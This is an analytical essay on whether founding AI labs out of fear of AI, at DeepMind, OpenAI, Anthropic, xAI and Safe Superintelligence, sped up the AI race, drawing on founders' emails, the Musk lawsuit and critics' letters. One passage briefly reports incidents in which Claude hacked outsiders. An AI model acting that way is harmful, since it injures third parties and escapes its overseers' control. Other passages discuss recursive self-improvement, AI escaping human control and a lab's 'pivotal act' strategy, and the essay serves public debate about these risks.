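# Did founding AI labs for safety speed up the AI race? The evidence, with comparisons from biodefense and arms programmes

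## How fear of AI led people to found AI companies

Risk-motivated entry means starting a dangerous activity because one fears how others will do it. The term fits, more or less closely, the founding of DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021), xAI (2023) and Safe Superintelligence (2024). Their founders said that advanced AI could do enormous harm, perhaps even end humanity, and then set out to build it. The first four became frontier labs, companies that train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. Frontier labs usually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for systems that equal or surpass human intelligence. Governments have followed the same reasoning outside AI. The United States built many more laboratories for dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001, and governments have begun weapons programmes because they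 feared a rival would get the weapons first.

Whether such entry helped or hurt depends on what would have happened if the entrant had stayed out. The rapid progress in AI since 2010 is weak evidence by itself, because Google, Facebook and several universities were working on the same methods. Judging OpenAI's effect, for example, means comparing what happened with a world in which its chief scientist had stayed at Google and its main donor had kept his money.

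People who argue about this often conflate three effects. Earlier arrival means that a given capability exists sooner than it otherwise would. Fiercer competition means a more intense race. A race is a contest in which the rewards for being first are large enough to tempt each party to spend less on safety. Higher total risk means a greater overall chance of catastrophe. One of these effects can occur without another. A new lab could bring a capability forward by a year and still lower total risk if it used its position to do safety work that nobody else would have done. Or it could leave the arrival date unchanged and intensify the race, for instance by pushing rivals to release models they had already built and were still testing.

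A company that talks about safety is not necessarily a risk-motivated entrant, since an ordinary commercial entrant may adopt the same language because it helps with recruits, customers or regulators. The two differ in motive, which outsiders cannot observe directly. The best evidence is therefore what founders wrote in private, before they had a product to sell, and what they gave up because of the fear they stated. Even this evidence rarely gives a clear answer, because a founder can sincerely fear a rival and also badly want to win.

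### DeepMind, 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Of the three, Legg has the clearest early record of concern about AI. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes Legg as "very candid" about the dangers in a 2011 interview with LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI risk. In that interview, Legg ranked AI as the top risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

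Some of the first money came from people who shared the worry, or who knew people who did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, first wanted to hasten the "singularity", the point at which machines speed up their own improvement, but later became the best-known person warning against it. Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's cofounders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel, Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had started the Singularity Summit, a conference, in 2006, and Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 meeting.

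After a year of preparation, Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house with a remark about chess ready, according to Business Insider's summary of a New York Times report. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, though the two pieces have the same value. Thiel agreed to a proper meeting the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's developers, joined later funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. In August 2011, Tallinn told a conference in Copenhagen that he feared AIs superior to humans would wipe us out. One listener wrote up the talk as *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011).

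DeepMind had at least one worried founder and took money from at least one very worried investor, but it fits the definition of risk-motivated entry only loosely. In 2010 it had no obvious rival to fear, and the surviving evidence of its founders' motives points as much to scientific ambition as to alarm. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis still describes the aim as building "the ultimate tool for science". The pitch that won over Thiel was about chess. DeepMind was important to the later foundings because its sale to Google in 2014 gave other people a company to fear.

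### OpenAI, 2015

The evidence for OpenAI is far better, because its founders argued by email and a lawsuit later made the emails public. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". If no one could, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied the same evening that it was probably worth a conversation.

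In the email, Altman's case for starting a new lab depends on two assumptions, that restraint is hopeless and that the current leader is the wrong one. He gave no argument for either.

A month later Altman sent a plan, which Field summarises with the other trial exhibits in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. Under the plan, the lab would "create the first general AI", a foundation would own the technology, and safety "should be a first-class requirement". Altman also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way. The idea of a safety board followed in October, with Altman and Musk as its first two members, to serve as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous. In November Musk proposed the name "Freemind", to contrast with what Musk called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Musk wrote that "action should follow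 belief" if AI really was the "biggest near-term existential threat".

This is good evidence of sincere fear, because the two men were writing privately and Musk was offering time and money with no return promised. But the fear was mostly about who would control the technology, and less about machines going wrong by accident. In February 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this line alongside Altman's remark about Google. Musk has since put more weight on safety in the ordinary sense, telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that OpenAI exists because Google's cofounder Larry Page did not take safety seriously enough.

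A lab can do useful work on preventing accidents from second or third place, but to be a counterweight to Google it has to be roughly as strong as Google. The founders' emails reflect this need year by year. On the day of OpenAI's public launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make the new staff "massive counteroffers". By December 2016 Musk regretted that OpenAI was a nonprofit, since "sense of urgency is not as high". In July 2017 he added China to his worries, and Greg Brockman, another cofounder, replied by outlining a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project. In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". When the exhibits mention slowing down, they mean slowing a competitor. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, urged that someone find a way to "slow Demis down", but Musk doubted that he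 could.

Some of those involved saw that the project might backfire. In April 2016, Musk asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer and described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher who had moved to Tesla, was more specific in January 2018, less than three years after the founding. He wrote that a lab that could not seriously compete with Google but went on publishing its research "might in fact be making things worse", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale.

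The same emails show other motives. In 2017 the founders concluded that donations would not pay for the computers they needed and began negotiating over a for-profit company. One draft gave Musk 51.20% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, 11.01% each. In an email to Musk and Altman that September, Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI's purpose was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and said the proposed structure would let him become the dictator. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return within two or three years drive their own decisions.

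Musk replied that he had had enough and would pay no more until they committed to the nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018 and told a friend that November that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight and would try to create one through Tesla. Altman wrote in August 2018, "I'm not doing this for the money anyway," and planned to take no shares. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that capped investors' returns and took a large investment from Microsoft.

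### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to former employees, the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part.

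If the account is right, Anthropic is a plain case of risk-motivated entry, but the account is a recollection given to a reporter years later, and nobody has published founding emails to check it against. The company's early choices lend the account some support. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its first employees came from the AI safety community, many of them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, so the people who left in alarm took with them much of the knowledge of how to build such systems. Anthropic describes its purpose as a "race to the top", the idea that a leading company's safety practices push its rivals to match them, and it later made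 pledges on that basis.

Musk founded xAI in 2023. That February, Altman texted Musk that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, and Musk apologised but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake" (Fortune, 2026). In March, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he registered xAI the same month. The record supports fear of OpenAI, a late entrant's ordinary wish to catch up, and a grudge as possible motives, but gives no way of weighing them.

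Safe Superintelligence is the youngest of the group. Sutskever sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, then backed Altman's return within days. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the new company that June with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their announcement, the founders promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and a business shielded from short-term commercial pressure. They also promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They did not criticise OpenAI in the announcement, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that Sutskever's distrust of Altman, documented since 2017, contributed to his decision to found a rival.

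### The lawsuit and the pattern of distrust

Musk's suit accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the founding mission for profit. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims "as untimely", Fortune (2026) reported. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. No ruling on the appeal had been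 reported by early December 2026. xAI's separate suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets also failed in June, and xAI filed a notice of appeal in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The verdict therefore leaves the question of motives open. The exhibits are more useful, though lawyers on each side chose them to win. OpenAI has published its own selection, which begins with Musk questioning the nonprofit structure in November 2015, before the lab launched. At trial, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known of the for-profit plan since 2017 and had pushed for one himself, even registering a company through his family office. They also defended the restructuring as necessary to compete with Google DeepMind, a significant admission for a lab that began as a remedy for Google's lead.

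Distrust of Google and Hassabis helped to produce OpenAI, and distrust of Altman's OpenAI then helped to produce Anthropic, probably xAI, and perhaps Safe Superintelligence. In each case the founders distrusted particular people, several of whom had also professed to worry about AI. This distrust is hard to resolve by founding another lab, because the new founders trust themselves but other people have no special reason to trust them. Brockman and Sutskever made nearly the same point to Musk in 2017, when they told him that the structure he proposed to guard against a possible dictator could itself produce one.

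This history is also biased toward founders. People who shared their fear but decided not to start AI companies left few court exhibits, so the surviving record makes starting one look like a more natural response to fear than it may have been.

By late 2026 the companies had grown far beyond what the founding emails described. Anthropic, with more than 5,000 employees, went public in November and was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading, though its value has since fallen towards $1 trillion. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI, and OpenAI was reportedly preparing to go public in the spring. Hassabis, who warned in June of a "race to the bottom" among the labs, is giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

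## The case that safety-minded founders sped up the race

Critics of the safety-minded founders often grant that they were sincere. Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until late summer 2026, calls the company's founding premise sincere but writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race". The strongest version of the argument is that fear produced more formidable competitors than greed alone would have. A company whose staff think humanity's survival may depend on its lead has a reason to keep going when an ordinary company might find the race too expensive and drop out, and it can recruit people who would never have worked for an ordinary company.

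### How a worried entrant could speed things up

A new lab could speed up AI in at least five ways. The most direct is by working out a method that others would have found later. To show that this happened, a critic needs to establish when the lab found the method and how close others were to finding it.

A demonstration can influence rivals even when they already have the method, because they may not be convinced it is worth the money. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but its leaders did not treat large language models as urgent until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

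A good reputation brings in money and talent. Zarkesh reports joining Anthropic largely out of belief in its premise, and working first on research into training models to operate a computer. That is capabilities work, meaning work that makes models more able, so concern for safety had brought Anthropic a capabilities researcher. It helped bring in early money too, since Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both major donors to AI safety, were among the company's first investors. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), but by then the company had a huge business, and there is no good way to tell how much less investors would have given a firm with a worse reputation.

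An extra competitor can also make the others hurry, even if it invents nothing. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Good evidence of such pressure would be a rival's decision to launch early or cut testing specifically because of Anthropic.

The last channel is a moral reason to stay ahead. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, offers a careful version in *Against SURA* (2026). He would prefer a global pause, but if governments cannot agree on one, he wants the companies that take alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) seriously to be as far ahead as possible. They could then stop on the brink of superintelligence and use their lead for alignment research. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network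 Ethereum, compares this plan with a jingoistic post by an American tech entrepreneur and concludes that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the reasoning is that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it quickly. Buterin claims only medium confidence in this. The comparison seems fair for the racing stage but less fair for what follows, because Alexander's plan depends on the leaders stopping. Zarkesh writes about whether they would stop after years of treating their lead as precious.

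### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh starts from the premise that the world is better off if the people developing AGI understand its dangers and will make sacrifices to avoid them. Anyone who thinks this describes Anthropic better than its competitors has an altruistic reason to want it to lead. Leading then becomes almost a duty, and compromising on a safety rule gets easier to defend because a rule that might make the company lose ground starts to look like a threat to safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case anyone had to make before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

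As evidence, Zarkesh describes a drift in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. A remark by Dario Amodei fits the middle stage. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes him telling a Future of Life Institute podcast, "I think we shouldn't be racing ahead." Zarkesh adds two examples of safety policies that gave way to competition. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to stop offering business customers "zero data retention", under which it does not store their data.

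Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's case for going fast weakens as its competitors behave better, because the company justifies its speed largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. Zarkesh thinks this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, above all Sam Altman and OpenAI. Individual employees have a similar incentive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may be doing harm. Zarkesh admits to the same motivated reasoning and saw its full extent only after leaving.

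Labs with a low opinion of their rivals will find it harder to cooperate on pacing the frontier, which means slowing the growth of the most capable models so that safety work can catch up. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, a closely guarded measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for a shared limit. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" and worries that Anthropic will struggle to extend the same trust.

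A refusal by Anthropic would be hard to interpret, though. Zarkesh admits that perplexity is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may think a limit based on it would favour OpenAI. Almost any mechanism will meet reasonable objections, and even Anthropic, let alone outsiders, may find it hard to separate those objections from Anthropic's competitive interests.

In the letter, Zarkesh praises Anthropic for the example its safety and transparency practices have set, its alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation and its efforts to warn people about the risks. More recently, Anthropic brought in external evaluators, delayed its next frontier pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Zarkesh does not want the company to close, because it is now in "an extraordinary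 position" to influence how AI develops.

Anthropic did delay a training run, so the pressure to stay ahead that Zarkesh describes must be strong but resistible. The letter also doesn't estimate how much sooner any capability arrived. Zarkesh says Anthropic sped up Chinese AI development through distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a better one, but Chinese developers could presumably have copied OpenAI's models instead. Zarkesh has also shown why Anthropic's low opinion of OpenAI deserves suspicion, but a convenient opinion can still be correct.

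### The earlier charge, from the years at OpenAI

Some critics think the acceleration began before Anthropic existed, with its founders' work at OpenAI. On this view, the founders were moderate accelerationists from the start, even if they didn't see themselves that way.

Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book on OpenAI, reports that Amodei wanted larger language models partly for a safety purpose. His researchers were developing a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they needed a model good enough to discuss human values. Amodei also came to think that scaling up language models was perhaps the fastest path to AGI. When it became clear that a bigger model might worsen the dangers OpenAI had warned about with GPT-2, he argued for scaling as fast as possible but withholding the model from release. Some colleagues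 preferred to scale gradually, but Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once.

An enlarged GPT-2 helped win over Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI. Four of Anthropic's seven founders worked on the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which any rival could read and which described how performance improves with more data, more computing power and larger models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in 2019, had already circulated a memo in favour of scaling.

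This history is better evidence of acceleration than anything in Zarkesh's letter because it involves specific methods, demonstrations and decisions by rivals. It also shows how a safety project can turn into capabilities work without anyone acting in bad faith. But it is evidence about OpenAI and its safety researchers. Anthropic was founded in 2021, after most of these events, so any claim that its founding sped up the race needs separate evidence.

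Defenders reply that early scaling may have made later progress less abrupt. Chips get better every year. If nobody had trained large language models until, say, 2028, there would have been a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump in capability once someone uses it. Starting early also gave people more years to study weaker systems. Critics answer that the boom itself pulled investment into chips, so computing power grew faster than it otherwise would have. Both effects are plausible, and it is not obvious which is larger.

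Another reply is that one more engineer joining a company of thousands may not speed up AI much, even if the people who led GPT-3 brought it forward by years. That engineer might do more good through safety work than harm by adding to the pace. This seems right, but it only defends joining a lab and doesn't address founding one.

### Coxon, Bengio and Soares

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. In his telling, understanding the danger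 better had not slowed Anthropic down.

Two people still at Anthropic backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks's statement is probably the best support for the moral channel, since he was speaking against his employer's interest. But it doesn't show how large that channel's effect is, because companies with no safety mission also feel commercial pressure and Marks did not say which motive was stronger.

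In *'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio writes that each American company thinks it must get there before the others because it alone will deploy the technology morally. At most one of them can be right, and outsiders cannot tell which from the strength of their conviction. Bengio rejects the argument for all of them because he thinks none is prepared to build AI safely. He adds that for years he too believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved.

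Bengio has a stake in the matter. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter is also a recruiting appeal. LawZero is not a frontier lab and has no shareholders, but Bengio, too, started building AI because he feared how others were doing it. He therefore objects to racing at the frontier, but not to building AI in response to fears about it.

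Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, is less sure that entering the race was wrong. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a deadly technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do "everything in your power" to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and he thinks Amodei falls short of this. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic. The exchange is evidence about Amodei's candour, and it bears on the speed of the race only if plainer speech would have led governments to slow everyone down. Soares may well believe it would have,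 but one interview is not enough to establish that.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The statement says Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, weakening its pledges, and lobbying for self-serving rules. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Soares.

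The statement has strikingly broad support, which limits what it can prove about speed. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement known as e/acc, can hardly object to Anthropic for hastening AI. Others, such as the Hugging Face cofounder Thomas Wolf, work for companies with a commercial stake in how people see Anthropic. The signatories share a distrust of what Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, calls "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

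The organisers' more detailed charges are that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it lobbied to weaken safety bills, and that it dropped its promises to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules tying safeguards to what its models can do. If all of this is true, Anthropic is inconsistent and less safe than it advertises. But only the claim about courting investors and employees describes a way of speeding up AI, and the signatories would still need to show that the branding brought in people or money that would otherwise have stayed out of frontier development. A company can also race hard without speeding up AI much, if it reaches each capability only a week before somebody else would have.

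A lab could be sincere about safety and still speed up AI a great deal, or be cynical and might have no effect on its pace, though critics often treat hypocrisy and acceleration as the same charge. Zarkesh's argument depends on the founders being sincere, because people who did not believe in the mission would feel no duty to lead.

### Would someone else have taken their place?

The standard objection to all this is that someone less careful will replace a cautious lab that stays out or a worried engineer who quits, leaving AI development no slower and somewhat less safe. Alexander applies this objection to companies already in the race. He coined the term SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view he opposes, and complains that its supporters have no plan for what happens if the other companies carry on. A safety-minded company that stops also gives up the lead it might have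 used for alignment research.

The objection that the founders were replaceable is stronger for some channels than for others. A company with a queue of applicants can replace an engineer within weeks, and if three labs are close to the same idea, losing one of them makes little difference. But in 2021 very few people had trained anything like GPT-3, so a group of them was much harder to replace. Even if others had taken their place a year later, the work would have been delayed by a year. The objection is weakest against the reputation channel, because some of the people who joined Anthropic for its safety mission would not have done frontier work for a lab they thought careless. Defenders can fairly say that the founders were ordinary as builders but unusually cautious, so that without them others would have built similar systems with less care. But their work on GPT-3 is evidence that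 they were unusual as builders too.

The objection also becomes partly self-fulfilling when many people accept it. If every worried researcher joins a lab because they are sure the others will, the labs fill up with people who are individually replaceable but could have refused together. Each additional company also adds a party that has to agree before a race can end, although a single giant employing the same people might be harder to stop than two smaller firms.

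Irving, who once argued for scaling at DeepMind and later signed the MisAnthropic Statement, has proposed a way to test the replacement argument. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he describes a lab that announces a pause in capabilities research, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. The lab loses some time if the argument is right, but may have started a wider pause if it is wrong. Irving concedes that conditional promises would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which they seldom do. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that, but he expects reasonable forms of stopping unilaterally to help on balance, even if the race continues.

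Only a lab that already exists can pause in this way, so the option to pause doesn't settle whether founding one was a mistake. That depends largely on how far behind the next developer was. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. If so, Alexander's plan would give alignment researchers very little extra time, too little to justify years of racing. But such a short lead also weakens the critics' case, because removing the leader would delay the frontier by only roughly a month, unless the follower is that close only because the leader showed it what to build.

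## The case that their entry made an unavoidable race safer

If the leading developers are only weeks apart, a founder who stays out delays dangerous AI by only weeks, and may leave it to people who worry less. People who defend risk-motivated entry build on that thought. Their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not any particular worried group takes part.
2. How safely it arrives depends on who is in the lead.
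3. Influencing the other developers requires being at or near the frontier.
4. The good an entrant does there outweighs any speed it adds to the race.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the newest version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers choose to do and is not fixed in advance, so a careful company can lower it, first in its own models and then across the industry. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, he says. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match them, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee all developers. He adds that by a "race to the top" he does not mean hurrying to finish a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one.

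Amodei claims that total risk could be lower with Anthropic than without it. This is the right claim to test, because a company could behave better than all its rivals and still leave the world worse off than if the company had never existed.

### From doubt to the lead

Anthropic's view of how close to the frontier it should be has changed a lot. In Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, but by March 2023 it had decided to do it and keep most of it quiet. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it existed largely because someone had to do safety research on frontier models. It gave four reasons why smaller models were not enough. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is "debate", in which AI systems argue with each other to help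 a human judge. Researchers also need to see how methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from them.

Anthropic acknowledged that safety research of this kind could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. In 2023, its policy was generally not to publish capabilities research, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the product that started the boom,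 so the delay is some of the best evidence that its caution was real.

It was never quite clear how far Anthropic meant to hold back. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong post about the company's essay, said an employee had told them that Anthropic wanted to be near the front for the sake of its research, "but not at the actual front of the pack". This account is secondhand, and at least one person who later joined Anthropic had never understood the company to be promising this.

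According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, nearly all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, though its contest with OpenAI later became too close to call.

### Amodei's reply to Calvin

In October 2026, Amodei defended leading the field as a strategy in a reply to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin was unhappy with how Anthropic had responded to the leak of its draft AI bill, and he listed nine recent actions that troubled him (reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz 2026). Four were about scale: a team designing chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks. Two were about weaker safety rules. The other three were the draft bill, a letter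 to Congress playing down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei answered with nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The company helped shape SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos models and issued long safety reports. It supported export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the US Department of War. It also published an essay on AI policy and contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

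The Mythos delay is the easiest to assess because its dates are known. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had the models in February. Until June, it let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them. Amodei wrote that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company at the frontier did therefore give up some of its lead for safety, as it should under this argument. But in October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic's restraint could have kept the capability scarce for about eight months at most. Delaying a release also does not by itself slow research on the next model.

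The biological safeguards fit the race-to-the-top argument less well. Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict they are and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point against Anthropic. The safeguards therefore had a real commercial cost, but some competitors apparently found it more profitable to offer weaker ones than to copy Anthropic's. SB 53 supports the argument better because it binds other developers too.

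Mowshowitz accepts that all nine steps were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Amodei described Calvin's four points about scale as ordinary business, defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary flexibility, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the other three matters better. Both lists can be accurate, since a company can make expensive sacrifices for safety while buying half a trillion dollars' worth of computing power. Comparing the lists does not show which set of actions affects total risk more.

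Amodei also told Calvin that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. In 2023 Anthropic gave a different reason, the need to study large models, which a lab can do from a few months behind. But a lab that wants to get its rivals to follow its example always has a reason to be further ahead, however large its lead already is.

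### Whether AI would arrive anyway

In 2023 Anthropic based its forecast of rapid progress mainly on computing power. Developers had been increasing the computation used for the largest models tenfold a year, and the scaling laws suggested that further increases would keep improving them. Anthropic's founders had worked on those laws and on GPT-3, so they had helped create the trend that made powerful AI look unavoidable. But the trend was already under way by 2021, and it would not have ended if one group had stayed out.

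Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the premise that the race was unavoidable by arguing that too many of the competitors do not believe in the risks and have no wish to slow down. He thinks they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He rejects the critics' picture of an industry in which everyone would like to go slowly but each company speeds up for fear of the rest.

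In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who often critiques tech executives' manifestos, rejects the claim that the race is unavoidable. He argues that technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation can change where the money goes. He also notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei called in September for slower development. Praise is easy to give, but it is some evidence that Anthropic's rivals are less eager to race than Karnofsky supposes. Soares more bluntly calls the claim that nobody can stop the race the AI leaders' "excuse".

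Amodei still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now thinks companies and governments can slow the pace. If they can, it is much less certain that someone would have built powerful AI on this schedule, though very plausible that someone would have built it eventually. The argument that Anthropic's speed did no harm depends on the claim that others would have built it just as soon.

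Amodei's word "undesirable" also suggests that inevitability is only part of his case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he objects that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Someone who wants the cures AI might bring has a reason to build it even if everyone else could be persuaded to stop.

### How much the leader matters

CA23 sets out a case for Anthropic's strategy, though it concludes that the strategy is deeply flawed. It infers from the company's behaviour that the strategy is to race to the most capable AI Anthropic thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. On this reading, Anthropic would then use far more powerful AI to attempt a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from other AI projects.

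CA23 offers six arguments that Anthropic's entry made the race safer. Permanently protecting humanity from extinction is very hard, and few people have a complete plan for it. Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary use. Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Its strategy might be the best possible one if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. Finally, people today are not especially moral, which might justify Anthropic's efforts to gather power.

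The argument about power has the same problem OpenAI's founders faced in 2017, when a group that distrusted everyone else's motives had to ask people to trust its own. The argument from negligible risk has a subtler weakness. In the optimistic scenario, one of three Anthropic described in 2023, existing safety methods are already almost good enough. Anthropic wrote that the stakes of anything it did would then be much lower, because catastrophic failures would be unlikely anyway. The condition under which CA23 finds the strategy optimal is therefore also the one in which a safety-minded leader is least needed, at least for preventing loss of control.

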